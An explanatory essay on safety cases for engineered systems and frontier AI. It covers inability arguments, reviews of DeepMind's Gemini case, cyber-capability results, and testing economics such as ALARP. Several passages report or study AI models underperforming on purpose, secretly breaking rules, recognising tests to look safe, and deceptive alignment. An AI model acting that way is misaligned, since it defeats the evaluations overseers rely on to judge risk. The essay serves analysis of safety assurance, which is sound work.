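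The reviewers also found the tests narrower than they looked. Nine of the eleven situational awareness tests required the model to realise that it couldn't finish a task without changing a configuration file. Only two of the five stealth tests meaningfully supported DeepMind's claim. DeepMind also took no steps to rule out the possibility that the model did badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. The reviewers concluded that the results moderately supported the claim that the model lacked the abilities *as tested*, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked them in real use.

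The reviewers' most interesting objection is to DeepMind's premise that ordinary oversight stops all but the most skilled employees from causing severe harm. DeepMind reasoned that a model under similar oversight would therefore need the same skill. The reviewers answered with two accidents that caused severe harm without any stealth. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, with estimated losses in Britain alone of $2 billion or more. In 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital released faulty code that sent over four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost the company more than $460 million.

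The CrowdStrike example is strong, but Knight Capital's loss falls below the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold for severe harm. DeepMind could also reply that it meant deliberate sabotage, although its claim as written covers severe harm of any kind.

DeepMind's diagram lists "threat modelling and examples" as the evidence for this premise, but when the reviewers looked in the paper, they found a short paragraph that contained neither. This partly supports both sides of the dispute. As Leveson would expect, the diagram made a bare assertion look like a supported claim. But it also stated the premise in one line and named its supposed evidence, so an outsider could check. In an ordinary report, the reviewers might not have realised how much depended on that paragraph.

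It is less clear how much of this came from the reviewers' elaborate method. They say that many of the points they later developed were already evident from the first reading, at least once they pooled everyone's notes, and that the more experienced members spotted more. Four significant points from that reading were never developed further. One was that DeepMind considered whether the model *could* scheme but not how likely it was to try. The two members who weighed the evidence with formal confirmation measures found the exercise valuable but the results not directly useful. DeepMind's paper had already named ten of the 20 defeaters in the final list, but it said that the case still held without estimating the risk from those doubts or explaining why that risk was acceptable.

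Barrett and colleagues found gaps in the argument, but they did not try to show that Gemini 2.5 Pro would cause severe harm, and they do not report any change that DeepMind made in response. They judged the case as if it supported a decision to deploy the model, though they admitted they couldn't tell whether DeepMind had used it that way or meant it as research. If it was research, the lack of a hazard log and numerical limits on risk is less surprising.

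Most of their recommendations follow from what they lacked. A developer should say which decision the case supports, define the harm, and describe the system and the setting in which people will use it. It should also state how long the case remains valid, which is particularly important for an inability argument because the developer is usually working to improve some of the abilities whose absence makes the model safe. The developer should estimate the risk from each remaining doubt and identify the weakest parts of its argument. If some evidence must stay confidential, the developer should say that it exists, explain its role and let trusted reviewers see it.

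Reviewers should set out to show that the system is unsafe. They should work alone before comparing notes, and form their own view of the risks before reading the developer's. Barrett and colleagues also recommend several rounds of questions and answers. They write that with closer contact, they could have rejected the case early and asked for the missing information instead of reconstructing it.

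### AI models as critics and reviewers

Four person-months is a long time for a company that wants to release a model soon, so researchers have tried using AI to find the gaps instead. An early test set a much easier task than finding gaps in a real case. In *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases*, Khakzad Shahandashti, Belle and colleagues (2023) asked an OpenAI model 22 questions about eliminative argumentation, the method of Goodenough and his colleagues. Some questions were about the method's rules, and others asked the model to make up a claim and a matching defeater. Two researchers marked the answers from 1 (totally correct) to 5 (incorrect), and the average was 1.40. The model handled the notation well, but an engineer can know the notation and still not think of restarts. The team left the search for defeaters in actual cases to later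 work.

Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs as Judges*, gave four AI models four published cases to review, including one for a pain-relief infusion pump. They used three styles of instruction and four review criteria from the GSN standard, and ran everything five times, which produced 960 reviews. One of the researchers then rated each review from 1 (best) to 5 (worst). These are the average ratings when the models had step-by-step instructions and a worked example:

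| Model | Informativeness | Coherence | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.2 | 1.9 | 2.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.3 | 2.2 | 3.1 |
| GPT-4o | 1.5 | 2.8 | 3.1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 1.5 | 2.5 | 3.6 |

All four models explained their objections well, but the objections were only moderately useful. This is dangerous because a busy engineer may mistake a detailed review for a good one.

The infusion pump's published case included an unsupported claim that the makers had dealt with overinfusion, meaning too much drug. DeepSeek-R1 flagged this gap and suggested adding test results or a hazard analysis. Gemini 2.0 Flash flagged it too, but also flagged the claim about underinfusion, which did have evidence. The two claims carried the same label by mistake, which seems to have caused the error.

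Other reviews referred to parts of a case that did not exist, missed unfinished claims, or overlooked some of the duplicate labels. Models also flagged documents as missing when the researchers had not given them those documents. The four models' scores for the quality of the cases agreed about as often as they would have by chance.

Yu and colleagues had no list of the real flaws in each case, so they could not say what share the models found. The models date from 2024 and the first half of 2025, and today's are far more capable, so the scores are a poor guide to what an AI reviewer could do now. In a 2025 assessment for NASA of the existing research on such tools, Graydon and Lehman concluded, according to Yu and colleagues, that nobody could yet say whether AI models could do assurance work automatically.

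Habli and colleagues suggest that safety cases may work by prompting engineers to understand their own system better, which might not happen if AI wrote the case. Better models may not solve this problem. The pump team found its fault because a person got stuck on a sentence about restarts. An AI model might have flagged the same problem, but it might also have written a plausible sentence without flagging anything.

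### The comparison that would settle it

Reviewers have found flaws in published arguments, but one reviewer will miss many that another finds. The evidence that writing a case helps a team find faults in the system itself still comes from the testimony of people who write cases. Neither kind of evidence shows whether other work requiring the same effort would have found more problems.

Habli and colleagues outline a study that would test this for aircraft software. Some projects would write a safety case, others would keep a detailed hazard log, and others would produce the documents that DO-178C requires. Researchers would assess how well each team understood the ways its software could contribute to an accident, then count safety incidents caused by software over five years of operation. Habli and colleagues think a more rigorous argument might make little difference for a familiar system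 such as wheel brakes, but reduce incidents for a new one such as software that taxis an aircraft without a pilot. They admit that the study would be expensive and that no company is likely to do its safety work twice for an experiment.

A smaller experiment could test the disputed point directly. Researchers would give many teams the same pump design, containing faults known only to the researchers, and randomly assign each team to write a safety case, do a hazard analysis such as STPA or hold an ordinary design review, all in the same number of hours. Independent reviewers would then read the teams' work, along with similar work on a sound version of the pump, and list the faults they found and rate how confident they were that the pump was safe. The critics would be right if reviewers who read safety cases were more confident in the faulty pump than the other reviewers and no better at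 finding its faults.

The experiment would need a lot of engineers. Suppose 40% of design-review teams find a particular fault, and writing a case raises this to 60%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need about 95 teams in each group. Putting ten faults in the design would reduce the number of teams needed. It wouldn't reduce it tenfold, because a team that finds one fault is more likely to find others.

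Faults that researchers plant may also be easier to foresee than real ones. A better source of faults would be old designs of products that manufacturers later recalled, whose faults surprised the original engineers. The researchers would have to disguise the products so that nobody on the teams recognised them.

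## Whether the method works when the builders do not understand the system

The fault in a recalled pump may have surprised its engineers, but they could have found it by studying their own design. The infusion pump team could look up which kind of memory held the limiter's count. The developers of a large AI model can inspect all of the billions of numbers that training adjusts, but they can't work out from them what the model will do in a new situation. An assurance case passes knowledge from builders to stakeholders, so it is unclear what it can pass on when the builders lack that knowledge.

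A written argument, access to failed tests and an independent auditor all move knowledge from someone who has it to someone who needs it. They help with the technician's note about the zero count, or with the evidence that Anthropic redacted from METR's report. They do little when nobody knows the answer. The builders then have to do more research, choose a design they understand better, or tell people that they don't know. AI companies know things about their models that outsiders don't, and there are also things about those models that nobody knows. An outsider may struggle to tell the two problems apart, because a company that can't explain its model can give the same reply as one that would rather not.

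### A pump with a learned limiter

Suppose the pump's manufacturer replaces the limiter with a neural network trained on records of a hundred thousand infusions. Every second, the network receives the flow reading, the motor's speed, the pressure in the tube and the dose the nurse entered, and it either cuts the motor's power or leaves it on. The manufacturer has a good reason for the change. The network picks up patterns that a simple count would miss, such as the drop in pressure when a fitting works loose. But several steps in the old case lose their support:

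| Step in the old case | With the learned limiter |
|---|---|
| The limiter allows at most sixty steps of 0.1 ml in any sixty minutes, so it allows at most 6 ml | Lost, because the network contains no such rule to calculate from |
| Stuck sensors, battery changes and restarts are the only situations that matter | Much weaker, because any unusual combination of readings might change the network's output |
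| The count survives a restart because the limiter stores it in permanent memory | Lost, because nobody knows how the network represents the past hour's dose, or whether it does |
| The pumps on sale behave like the test pumps | Kept, provided they have the same parts and run the same version of the network |
| No more than 6 ml arrived within sixty minutes in any of three hundred power-cut trials | Kept if the engineers repeat the trials and get the same result, but it supports less |

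The trials are weaker evidence for the network than they were for the old limiter, because the engineers knew the rule the limiter followed. If it counted correctly after a power cut at one moment, they had reason to expect the same after a power cut a second later. They have no such reason with the network. Three hundred passes still support a claim of fewer than 1 overdose in 100 restarts, as long as the trials resemble restarts on a ward, because that statistical argument never depended on knowing how the pump works. But the engineers also used their understanding to judge which differences between the bench and the ward were important.

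The manufacturer could keep the old limiter and add the network beside it, letting the network stop the motor early but never keep it running. The claim about overdoses would then rest on the old argument, and only the claim that the patient gets enough of the drug would depend on the network. Bloomfield and Rushby favour this arrangement for AI, in which a simpler system guards one that nobody can fully explain. It works for the pump because a device can measure an overdose in millilitres, but nobody has an equally simple device that can detect whether a program written by a general-purpose AI model will hurt someone.

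### How safety cases reached AI developers

Two papers from 2024 brought the idea to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, written at the Centre for the Governance of AI, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) argue that as models become more capable, it matters more that developers can explain why their models are safe enough. They note that aviation and nuclear power already use safety cases, and think such cases could help companies regulate themselves and governments regulate companies.

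Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases: How to Justify the Safety of Advanced AI Systems*, proposed a method for writing one. The developer divides the whole system into smaller ones, such as an AI agent together with a classifier that monitors its outputs. For each of these, the developer looks for ways it could cause an unacceptable outcome on its own and argues that they are improbable. The developer then does the same for harm that could arise from the smaller systems interacting. Clymer and colleagues sort the arguments a developer could use into four types:

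- An inability argument is that the model couldn't cause the harm even without any safeguards.
- A control argument is that the model couldn't cause the harm given the safeguards around it.
- A trustworthiness argument is that the model could cause the harm but will consistently behave well.
- A deference argument is that AI advisers with a good record judge the system to be safe.

Developers have since taken up the idea, at least in what they publish. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) reports that Anthropic and Google DeepMind both refer to safety cases in their safety frameworks. DeepMind also published the inability case for Gemini 2.5 Pro that outside reviewers later examined. OpenAI went further in September 2026 with *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which says that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before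 continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. Ideally, the documentation would be as good as a safety case, a goal the company calls an "aspirational north star". It admits that such cases will be hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation, because new complexity emerges at each level of capability.

### An inability argument step by step

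The manufacturer could explain how the pump's old limiter prevented harm. An inability argument doesn't require such an explanation. Developers only need to show that the model is bad at something, which is probably why they have relied on this argument so much.

Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, worked out such an argument for cyberattacks. Some of them worked at the UK AI Safety Institute, which has since become the AI Security Institute. Their template is a skeleton that a developer would fill in for a particular model, and it uses the claims, arguments and evidence of CAE. Each claim supports the one above it only if something else is also true:

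| Claim | What else must be true |
|---|---|
| Deploying the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk | |
| The model can't make a technical non-expert as good as a cybersecurity apprentice at finding and exploiting flaws in critical infrastructure | This is among the easiest ways to cause unacceptable harm, and the developer has dealt with the others |
| The model can't raise a non-expert's results to an apprentice's level on two sets of hacking exercises | People who do badly on the exercises would do badly against real targets |
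| The model scored below the apprentice's level in every kind of test | The tests cover the ways an attacker might use the model |
| The scores show the best the model can do | The testers tried hard enough, and the model didn't underperform on purpose |

Goemans and colleagues state the top claim in words rather than as a probability because they think nobody can yet reliably evaluate numerical limits on AI risk, and connecting test scores to such a limit would suggest a precision that doesn't exist.

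The template by Goemans and colleagues separates conventional cyberattacks from new kinds that only AI would make possible. Testers can't check whether the model can carry out an attack nobody has imagined, so the developer instead promises to monitor for such attacks, revise the case when one appears, and take the model offline in an emergency. The two defeaters they name are that the harm could come faster than the developer can respond, and that the developer would have strong commercial reasons not to withdraw the model.

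For conventional attacks, the developer describes who might attack, how, and what the target is. The template calls each combination a risk model, and the second row of the table is one example. There are far too many to test, so the developer tests whether the system can carry out the easiest ones and reasons that if it can't, it can't carry out the harder ones either.

Inferring that failure on an easy task means failure on a harder one is safer for people than for AI models, whose abilities don't always follow the human order of difficulty. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives results for two OpenAI models on attacks against real software and hardware. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded on 14% of the easy challenges, 15% of the medium ones and 17% of the hard ones. The later GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 63%, 30% and 39%. Both did better on hard challenges than on medium ones, although neither solved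 any in the top category, elite. The differences may be partly chance, but Sol's scores suggest that failing an easy task is weak evidence that a model would fail a harder one.

The exercises in the next step are "capture the flag" puzzles, in which the player tries to find a string of characters hidden in a computer system. They are easy to mark because the player either finds the string or doesn't. To set the pass mark, the developer needs to know how well non-experts and apprentices do without the model. Experiments can measure this, but volunteers may not be as determined as real attackers. The evaluators may also be tempted to choose puzzles that the model does badly on, since a low score lets the developer release the model.

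The last row of the table is the hardest to support. A model's score depends heavily on its instructions, the software tools it can use and any extra training for the task. Testers are supposed to keep improving all of these until further effort makes little difference. Even then, a hostile government might train the model on a private collection of software flaws and get better results than the testers did. Goemans and colleagues suggest setting the pass mark low enough to leave a margin for this.

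They are open about how much remains unsupported. For example, they assume without evidence that weak testing and deliberate underperformance are the only important reasons a score might be too low. They say the core challenge for such cases is perhaps uncertainty about whether a list is complete. The pump's engineers faced this challenge too, but they could at least trace which parts could affect the count.

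### Why inability arguments expire

In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, the AI Security Institute's simulation of an attack on a small, weakly defended company network. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 of the 32 steps. The next best model averaged 16.

The AI Security Institute then built harder networks with advice from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. The hardest was Zero Energy, a simulated company network whose security design experts had reviewed. The institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes it as having no intentionally planted way in. According to the institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), both of these OpenAI models took over the network in every completed run without human help, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

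Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the model succeeded in all 12 of its attempts. The fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing. By the same arithmetic as for the pump's tests, this result gives 95% confidence that the model would succeed on this network at least 78% of the time.

Thesis9 cautions that the institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, that no security team was defending the network and that a setup error gave the models a head start. The lack of defenders and the head start are good reasons not to assume the models would do as well against a real company. The disabled safeguards matter for judging how dangerous the public version is, but an inability argument has to hold without safeguards. A developer could no longer use the 2024 template to argue that either model is safe.

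A developer can't rely on an old inability argument for a new model, because the argument depends on test scores that the new model will probably beat. How long an argument lasts depends on how far the model is from a dangerous level of capability and how fast models are improving. The institute measures progress by the longest cybersecurity tasks that models complete 80% of the time, with length defined as the time a human expert would need. Suppose today's best model can handle two-hour tasks, and a developer judges that sixteen-hour tasks would be dangerous, which is three doublings away. In November 2025 the institute estimated that each doubling took 8 months, which would give the developer two years. In February 2026 it revised the estimate to 4.7 months, which would give about fourteen months. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that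 newer models have exceeded these projections too, so a developer could easily set an expiry date for the argument that is too late.

The argument can also become outdated even if the model never changes. People keep finding better instructions and tools, so the same model may be able to do more in December than its developer measured in June. Tests also become less useful, because a test that the best models always pass can't show the limits of their abilities. *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (Shanklin, 2026) reports that the institute had expected the Zero Energy test to last "for a lot longer".

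OpenAI had already given up its inability claim before the institute's result. Under the company's rules, a model reaches the "Critical" level if, for instance, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of all severity levels in many well-defended real systems without human help. While Astra was still in development, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that the model had reached this level, and it tested its safeguards and security more heavily as a result. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that the company's new monitoring adds about 20% in computing overhead. A company whose inability argument no longer holds therefore needs protections it did not need before, and evidence that they work.

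### When a model can recognise a test

Behavioural tests are useful only if a model behaves in use as it did in testing. Unlike the pump, an AI model may be able to recognise a test from signs in its instructions. It might then hide an ability or avoid behaviour that it would show elsewhere.

Take a test with a likelihood ratio of 19, which safe models pass 95% of the time and unsafe ones 5% of the time. Now suppose that unsafe models recognise the test 80% of the time, and then do as well as safe ones. They will pass it 77% of the time:

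0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.77

The ratio falls to 0.95 / 0.77, or about 1.2, so a pass now provides almost no evidence. Repeating the test adds little more if the model detects it by the same signs each time.

In 2024, Goemans and colleagues treated deliberate underperformance as hypothetical and thought current models very unlikely to be capable of it. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Schoen and colleagues, including researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI, measured how often models took "covert actions", such as secretly breaking a rule or doing badly on a test on purpose. They then trained the models to reason about principles against such behaviour before acting. The rate of covert actions in OpenAI's o3 model fell from 13% to 0.4%.

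But the models' written reasoning often showed that they knew they were being tested. The researchers found evidence that this awareness reduced covert actions and that its absence increased them, so they couldn't rule out that part of the improvement came from models recognising the tests. The test scores alone can't establish whether the 0.4% is about right for ordinary use or far too low.

This problem affects claims of inability and good behaviour much more than claims of ability. GPT-6.2 Astra could not have faked its takeover of Zero Energy. If it had failed, the institute would have had to ask whether it was incapable, lacked the right tools or held back.

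### The criticism from safety engineers

Feakins and colleagues work at the University of York, and one of them, Ibrahim Habli, also outlined the study comparing safety cases with other safety work. They think AI researchers have borrowed the name "safety case" without much of the method. The 2024 papers justified using safety cases for AI by pointing to their use in nuclear power and aviation. That justification no longer holds if AI developers leave out what those industries do.

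Feakins and colleagues' main complaint is that most AI safety cases start too late. These cases address the decision to deploy a finished model, so they amount to an argument that the developer tested the model and found nothing bad enough to stop the release. Aerospace engineers also test engines, for example by checking what a bird strike does to the blades. But an engine is safe because of decisions they made throughout its design, and the tests are only one part of the argument. Feakins and colleagues want AI developers to start the safety case during design, by considering which data to leave out of training or whether a new design would make the model's reasoning harder to read, and to continue it until they retire the model. OpenAI's later proposal to require documentation before continuing a training run moves in this direction.

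They also object to details of the papers, such as the cyber template's move from evidence about monitoring and emergency plans to a claim about new kinds of attack, without an argument connecting the two. The criticism is fair because a reader needs to know why those plans would be enough, especially when, according to the template, harm could come too fast for them.

Another objection is weaker because it confuses two proposals that share a name. Clymer and colleagues suggest that regulators should review "risk cases" alongside safety cases, and Feakins and colleagues reply that Britain's Ministry of Defence considered risk cases and rejected them. The ministry was considering Haddon-Cave's proposal, made after the Nimrod crash, to replace safety cases with risk cases. Clymer and colleagues use the term for an opposing argument that the system is dangerous, which is closer to Bloomfield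 and Rushby's countercase.

Feakins and colleagues sketch a case in GSN to show what they want instead. The top goal is that a frontier AI system does not lead to catastrophic impact. Two hazardous events appear beneath that goal. One is that the model helps someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The other is deceptive alignment, in which a model appears to share its developer's aims during training but has different ones. For each event, the argument covers controls during development, at deployment and afterwards.

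They work through the weapons hazard in more detail. The model learns about dangerous subjects from its training data, which is too large for developers to remove every trace of them. The developer therefore trains the model on human ratings of its answers, so that it refuses harmful requests. Because this training is imperfect, the developer adds the same kind of training that Schoen and colleagues tested. Someone responsible for the risk then decides whether to accept what remains. This includes a side effect of training on human ratings, which can make a model more likely to flatter its users.

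The case study shows where a developer could intervene before deployment, but it doesn't show that the interventions are enough. Its evidence comes from published research on various systems, so it isn't a case for any particular model. Feakins and colleagues cite the fall in covert actions from over 10% to under 1% as an example of risk reduction, and suggest that a developer might accept the rest as residual risk. If models behaved better partly because they recognised the tests, nobody knows how large that residual risk is.

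Starting earlier would probably help, since it gives developers more chances to prevent a problem. But developers cannot calculate the effect of a change the way an aerospace engineer can calculate how much more force a thicker blade will withstand. If they remove documents from the training data, they have to train the model and test it to find out what changed, so they depend on behavioural evidence again. Feakins and colleagues themselves expect formal methods, which use mathematical proof to check software, to struggle with large neural networks.

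### Whether the basic terms still apply

Austin Long, a doctoral student in York's safety assurance community, doubts that better engineering practice will be enough. In *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem* (2026), he argues that engineers who apply the method to advanced AI immediately run into unsolved scientific problems in agent foundations, the theoretical study of what an agent is, what it means for an agent to have goals, and how an agent relates to the world around it.

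Safety engineers begin by drawing the system's boundary, usually around the parts the designer controls. The pump team had to decide whether to include the tube, but the tube stayed in one place. An AI agent can write a new program and run it on a rented server. The developer doesn't control the server and may not know about the program, so the program would usually fall outside the boundary. But leaving it out would exclude some of the harm people most want to prevent. Reviewers already had trouble telling whether "the model" in DeepMind's case included its tools, even though DeepMind had chosen them.

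Engineers then describe the conditions in which the system will operate. Long explains that they usually don't try to show it is safe in contrived situations outside its design, and that they focus on intended use rather than deliberate misuse. A driverless car's makers can restrict it to certain roads and weather, but people bring almost any task to a general-purpose model, and the cyber template is entirely about misuse. A capable agent can also change its own conditions, for example by taking over a network and gaining access and tools it didn't have at the start. In Zero Energy, both models used routes that the institute hadn't planned.

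Definitions of harm vary too. Clymer and colleagues count billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths as catastrophic. Feakins and colleagues apply this definition to a model whose developer gave it slightly the wrong goal. Engineers would normally call that a hazard whatever the size of the eventual damage, but a case limited to catastrophes might ignore it until someone could foresee thousands of deaths. Such a case could also leave out a chatbot that harms its users' mental health.

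Developers can deal with some of this by choosing and stating their own definitions, as DeepMind's reviewers did when they set a threshold for severe harm. A chosen definition is good enough for a narrow claim, such as that a model can't do better than an apprentice on a set of hacking puzzles. It helps less with a claim that a highly capable agent won't cause a catastrophe, because any limit on the system or conditions the claim covers may exclude the events that would cause one. Long's argument is therefore a bigger problem for claims about what future models will do than for claims about what current models can't do, though developers can make fewer claims of the second kind as models become more capable.

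### What an unfinished case can tell people

Supporters can reply that even a case nobody can complete is informative, because it shows which step lacks support. Goemans and colleagues expect imperfect cases to make developers reason more rigorously and to expose specific disagreements. Researchers also use unfinished cases to plan their work. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) outlines an argument that a model trained by debating is safe. The argument depends on four claims: that the model has become good at debating, that good debating implies it is mostly honest, that it won't become much less honest in use, and that its users can tolerate some errors. The sketch lists the open problems researchers would have to solve to make the argument convincing. *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases* (Pfau, 2025) describes how the institute's alignment team divides large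 safety claims into smaller problems that different people can work on at the same time.

The reply is right about researchers, who need to know what to work on next. But a government or a member of the public wants to know whether a particular model is dangerous, and an unfinished case may not help them much. Suppose nobody can complete a case for any highly capable model. An unfinished case would then be equally likely for a safe model and a dangerous one (a likelihood ratio of 1), because the gap would reflect the state of the science rather than the particular model.

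People can learn more from why an argument is incomplete than from the fact that it is. If a developer can't complete an inability argument because the model passed the tests for a dangerous ability, people learn that the model has that ability. OpenAI's statement that it couldn't rule out the Critical level was useful in this way, and it led to stronger safeguards. If the argument is incomplete because nobody can rule out that the model underperformed on purpose, people learn only that the tests are weaker evidence than they seemed.

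The developer could have reported either fact without a safety case. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher whom Feakins and colleagues discuss, thinks that safety cases harm people's reasoning and that developers should focus on collecting evidence. A plain risk report wouldn't need to argue for a conclusion, so its writers would have less reason to hide a gap. But they might never notice that their conclusion depended on the missing step.

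Admitting ignorance also has to affect a decision. Some people in the AI industry want to control the speed of development by requiring each company to convince outside auditors that its model is safe, and to stop until it can. In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, Westover (2026) argues that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case for a model capable enough to be dangerous. He says the auditors would therefore have to rely on unprincipled judgement, under great pressure to let development continue. He expects companies would carry on much as before, "but now with a stamp of approval".

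If the auditors instead rejected every unfinished case, they would block all highly capable models, including any that were safe. That would be a consistent policy for a government that considers the risk too high, but it would need the power to enforce it. Britain has no law that would let it stop a release on these grounds. By contrast, a hospital can buy a different pump if the builders admit they don't know what the limiter does after a restart.

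## How to decide that there is enough evidence

Whether there is enough evidence to accept a system depends partly on what people will use if they reject it. Suppose a hospital's nurses set drips by hand and give an overdose in about 1 infusion in 200, while tests support the claim that a new pump does so in fewer than 1 in 1,000. Further tests might uncover another fault, but the nurses would keep setting drips by hand in the meantime, so the hospital could sensibly accept the pump now. A second hospital already owns pumps that give an overdose in 1 infusion in 50,000, and it would be foolish to replace them on the same evidence.

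How much evidence is enough depends on how bad the harm would be, what more testing would cost, what people gain from the product, and who gets the gains or suffers the harm. No test report contains these things. They matter even under Bloomfield and Rushby's standard, which is to stop when no credible doubt remains that could change the decision, because a doubt that would change a decision about a reactor might not change one about a toaster.

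### When another test stops being worth its cost

Some invented numbers show how these considerations combine. Releasing a product brings benefits worth 100, but the product has a 5% chance of containing a serious flaw, which would cost 1,000. A test costs 5, finds the flaw 80% of the time if there is one, and never raises a false alarm. If the test finds the flaw, the builder abandons the product and gets nothing for it.

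Releasing the product untested is worth 50 on average:

100 − 0.05 × 1,000 = 50

With one test, the builder finds the flaw 4% of the time and releases the product the other 96%. The remaining 1% is the chance of releasing a product whose flaw the test missed. The average value rises to 81:

0.96 × 100 − 0.01 × 1,000 − 5 = 81

If the product passes the first test, the chance that it has the flaw is 0.01 / 0.96, or about 1.04%. Finding the flaw would save 1,000 but lose the 100 from releasing the product, a net gain of 900. A second, independent test is therefore worth 0.0104 × 0.8 × 900, or 7.5, which is 2.5 more than it costs. By the same calculation, a third test would lose about 3.5, so the builder should stop at two.

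| Tests passed so far | Chance of a flaw | Value of another test | Gain after paying for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 36 | 31 |
| One | 1.04% | 7.5 | 2.5 |
| Two | 0.21% | 1.5 | −3.5 |

The builder stops with a 0.21% chance of a flaw because reducing it further would cost more than it saves. The builder doesn't need to know the initial 5% chance very precisely to reach a sensible answer. If it were 1%, one test would be enough, and if it were 20%, the builder should run three. Making the flaw ten times as costly also adds only one test, because each independent test removes about four-fifths of the remaining chance.

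Wrongly assuming that two tests are independent can matter more. If the second test has the same blind spot as the first, it will miss every flaw the first missed, so it adds nothing and wastes 5. The builder may also believe that the chance of a flaw has fallen to 0.21% when it is still 1.04%, about five times as high. The pump's original bench tests had such a blind spot, since none of them included a restart.

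### When somebody else bears the loss

So far, the builder has borne the whole loss. Suppose it bears only a tenth, and patients and other outsiders bear the rest. A flaw now costs the builder 100. Releasing untested is worth 95 to it, and testing once first is worth only 90:

Untested: 100 − 0.05 × 100 = 95

Tested once: 0.96 × 100 − 0.01 × 100 − 5 = 90

The builder will skip the test, although the test would raise the total value for everyone from 50 to 81. It has no reason to look for the flaw, because it gains 100 and loses 100 by releasing a flawed product, which is no worse for it than abandoning the product. With these numbers, the builder would have to bear more than 22.5% of the loss before it benefited from running the first test, and more than 70% before it benefited from running the second. An honest company could therefore present a case with too little evidence and think it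 had done enough.

An approver can have the opposite problem. An official who takes the blame for an accident but gets no credit for a useful product has a reason to keep demanding tests long after they stop being worthwhile. Patients may never know that an earlier approval would have helped them.

### As low as reasonably practicable

British safety law requires whoever creates a risk to count the possible harm to other people and give it extra weight. The main precedent is *Edwards v. National Coal Board*, a 1949 case about whether a mine owner should have secured the roof and sides of an underground road. The Court of Appeal held that the owner had to compare the risk with the money, time and trouble needed to avert it, and could refuse a precaution only if these were in "gross disproportion" to the risk. Engineers call the resulting standard ALARP, for "as low as reasonably practicable".

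HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* calls spending £1 million grossly disproportionate if it spares five workers bruised knees, but clearly proportionate if it prevents an explosion that could kill 150 people. Most decisions fall between these extremes. An ordinary cost-benefit analysis rejects a precaution when its cost exceeds its benefit, but under ALARP the builder must still adopt it unless the cost is *grossly* higher.

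Neither the courts nor HSE has a formula for "gross". HSE's nuclear inspectors start from rules of thumb that HSE submitted to the 1987 inquiry into the Sizewell B reactor. For risks to workers, the cost of a safety measure could be up to three times its benefit before the disproportion counted as gross. For risks to the public, the limit was two times the benefit when the risk was low and ten times when it was high. Suppose a valve that stops the drug from running through a loose fitting would cost £250,000 to fit to all the pumps and would prevent harm worth £100,000. The cost is 2.5 times the benefit, so under these rules the manufacturer could refuse to fit the valve if the risk to patients was low, but not if it was high.

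The same reasoning can apply to tests. In the stopping example, the third test costs about three times the harm it would prevent on average, and a fourth would cost about fifteen times the harm it would prevent. A factor of ten would therefore require three tests instead of two. This is only an analogy, because HSE wrote its factors for safety measures rather than for evidence, but HSE does expect a more rigorous argument when the initial risk is greater.

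Other rules make the standard harder to manipulate. A company can't argue that it can't afford a precaution, because HSE ignores its finances. Nor can it rely on a cost-benefit analysis alone or use one to undermine established good practice. HSE also gives extra weight to accidents that could kill many people, on the grounds that society is more averse to one accident killing ten people than to ten accidents killing one each.

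One objection is that a company that spends £10 to prevent £1 of harm could often have protected more people by spending the money elsewhere. HSE's partial answer is that estimates of risk are imprecise, and that errors do more damage when the risk is high. This justifies giving some extra weight to preventing harm, but it doesn't show that the right factor is ten.

ALARP also sets no upper limit on risk, so a very dangerous activity could meet the standard if every way of making it safer was prohibitively expensive. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) therefore suggests limiting the yearly risk of death to about 1 in 1,000 for workers and 1 in 10,000 for members of the public. HSE says that people will sometimes come to harm even when a risk is as low as reasonably practicable.

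### What 271 million driverless miles support

In 2016 researchers at RAND, an American research organisation, estimated that driverless cars would have to travel 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that they killed people no more often than human drivers did. They applied the failure-free testing formula to the American rate of about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A hundred test cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would have needed about twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

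The driverless taxi company Waymo has now covered almost that distance, with 271.3 million miles driven on public roads without a human driver by the end of June 2026. It calculates that its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than average human drivers would have had over the same distance (about 180 instead of more than 1,000) and 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death (about three instead of 58).

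These figures don't complete RAND's test, because Waymo groups deaths with serious injuries. But injury crashes are hundreds of times more common than deaths, so they provide useful evidence much sooner. The method is Waymo's own, and human crash records are incomplete because drivers don't report every crash to the police. Waymo adjusts for this when it counts injury crashes, but not when it counts serious ones. A separate study found a smaller but still large difference. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* reports 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, over roughly 50 million miles.

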